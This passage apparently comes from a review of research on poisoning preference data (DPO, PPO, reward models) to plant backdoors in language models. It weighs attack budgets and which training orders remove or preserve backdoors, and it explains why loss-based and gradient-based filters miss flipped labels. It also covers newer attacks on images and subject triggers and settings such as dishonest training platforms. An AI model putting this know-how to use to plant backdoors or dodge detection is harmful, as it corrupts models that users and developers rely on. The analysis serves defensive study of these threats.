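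Sanderson and colleagues also argue that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed budget between the two stages. However, they add percentages of datasets that differ greatly in size. Only 4,500 supervised examples are refusals, so 0.5% of them is about 23. If the preference data contains about 42,500 comparisons, the split attack in the fourth row uses roughly 450 examples, compared with 640 for the 1.5% attack on DPO alone. The advantage of splitting looks larger when measured in examples. The attack in the last row, which they say failed despite a bigger budget, uses only about 300 examples, so by this count its budget was smaller.

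They also conclude that preference training only deactivates a backdoor from the supervised stage. Clean DPO and clean PPO both reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero, while poisoned preference training preserved it. But in the successful attacks, the poisoned preferences supported the backdoor from the start, so it never had to be reactivated. When Sanderson and colleagues ran clean DPO and then poisoned PPO on Llama 3 8B, the backdoor did not return. This is better evidence that clean preference training can largely remove the backdoor.

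In one test, a backdoor introduced during DPO persisted through later PPO, but the PPO reward model was trained on data that was 5% poisoned, so the test does not show whether clean PPO would remove the backdoor. Reinforcement learning that scores responses by fixed rules, such as checking the answer to a maths problem, uses no preference labels, so label flips cannot corrupt its rewards.

### Robust losses and filters

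Fu and colleagues repeated their deterioration attack on Llama 2 7B with five losses. These were DPO, IPO and rDPO, along with SimPO, which has no reference policy, and SLiC-HF, which trains the policy to separate the two responses by a fixed margin. The numbers below are average changes in the reward score for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with a model trained on clean data.

| Loss | Fall with the trigger | Change without the trigger |
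|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |

Fu and colleagues describe IPO as the most resilient because it has the smallest fall with the trigger, but it also has the largest change without the trigger. For helpfulness, the fall with the trigger was 30 points and the change without it was 21. If the 21-point change was also a fall, much of the damage had spread to ordinary prompts, which would make the attack easier to notice but wouldn't make IPO safer for users.

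They also call rDPO more vulnerable, although its average fall is smaller than DPO's. The difference is small and comes from only one model, so it doesn't show whether rDPO helps or hurts. rDPO is unlikely to help much against a trigger attack, because it assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In such an attack, almost every label on triggered prompts is wrong, while the attacker leaves the other labels unchanged.

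Pathmanathan and colleagues tested filters that look for unusual comparisons. Neither the model's internal representations nor its gradients separated the flipped comparisons from the clean ones. Removing the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss also missed most of the flipped ones. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss would have caught 60% of the score-selected flips, but did not work for random or gradient-selected flips.

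A model that has learned the trigger can fit the flipped labels well, so their loss is no longer high. This is also a problem for Dr. DPO and trimmed maximum likelihood, which give less influence to comparisons that fit badly. They would have to suppress the flipped comparisons before the model learned the trigger.

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), Junlin Wu and colleagues report similarly poor results for attacks on reward models, against which several leading defences designed for other kinds of poisoning had at best limited success. The evidence for the trimming defences that Yang and colleagues proposed in October 2026 comes only from frozen features and a small network, so their value for a full language model is unknown.

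### Newer attacks

Most of the models in the older studies, such as Llama 2 and FLAN-T5, are now several generations old. Sanderson and colleagues' 2026 results on Qwen3 give no sign that newer models resist triggered flips better. Random flips in 2% of the data were enough to poison the smallest Qwen3 model under DPO, compared with 4% to 5% for Llama 2, although the two studies measured harm differently.

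*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment that trained two models for one epoch using DPO with LoRA, on data in which 10% of the comparisons favoured negative statements about AI. The trigger was a subject rather than a fixed phrase. The attack made both models more likely to produce these statements on held-out prompts, but the preference they had learned carried over only partially to what they wrote. Testing how a model ranks the poisoned comparisons can therefore overstate an attack's effect on its responses.

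Attackers may not need wrong labels. *DPOison-VL* (2026) considers DPO for models that take both images and text. The attacker contributes comparisons in which the preferred response really is better, but alters the images in ways people cannot see. The attack needs no trigger after training. Because none of the labels is wrong, a developer who checked every one would find nothing to correct, and rDPO's noise model would not apply.

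### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies documents preference poisoning in a deployed system. This is weak evidence that deployed systems are safe, because a triggered attack can leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and a developer who discovered one might not publish the finding.

Attackers could plausibly get the access they need in several settings. Rando and Tramèr warn that curating preference data may become harder if developers automatically train on feedback from public chat services. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a dishonest training platform, which could poison a model even if the developer supplied clean data, by finding the comparisons on a chosen topic and flipping their labels before fitting the reward model.

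It is less clear how many comparisons an attacker would need to poison in a larger dataset. In a dataset of 200,000 comparisons, 0.5% is 1,000 and 5% is 10,000, and Rando and Tramèr consider 5% likely to be impractical. However, if the clean data do not counteract a trigger, the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share. The main flip experiments varied the share within a dataset of roughly fixed size, so they cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the share.

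Work on public leaderboards, where users vote between two models' answers, gives some indirect evidence. In simulations, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that the number of dishonest votes needed to raise a model's rank by a given amount grew in proportion to the total number of votes. But those votes change a model's ranking rather than its training, and unlike triggered flips, they compete directly with honest votes on the same models.

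### Which comparisons are like for like

For each study, the table lists the comparison that comes closest to changing only one factor, and why its result can't be compared directly with the others.

| Study | Method and corruption | Closest like-for-like comparison | Obstacle to wider comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO; flips with and without a trigger | Random and selected flips on the same model | The PPO figure comes from another study |
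| Fu and colleagues | DPO and four other losses; rewritten or swapped responses with a trigger | Different models with one trigger; five losses on Llama 2 7B | No reward-model RLHF; results vary greatly with the trigger |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO; triggered flips | Different poisoned shares, at the reward-model and policy stages | No DPO; poisoned supervised data |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Best-of-N; injected comparisons without a trigger | Clean and poisoned reward models choosing among the same responses | No PPO or DPO; the aim is to promote or criticise an entity |
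| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO and PPO; random triggered flips | DPO and PPO on the same preference data | Uncertainty about which model produced the PPO results |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | DPO; poisoned comparisons with a subject as the trigger | Ranking of poisoned comparisons and text on held-out prompts, for the same model | No PPO; a different kind of trigger |
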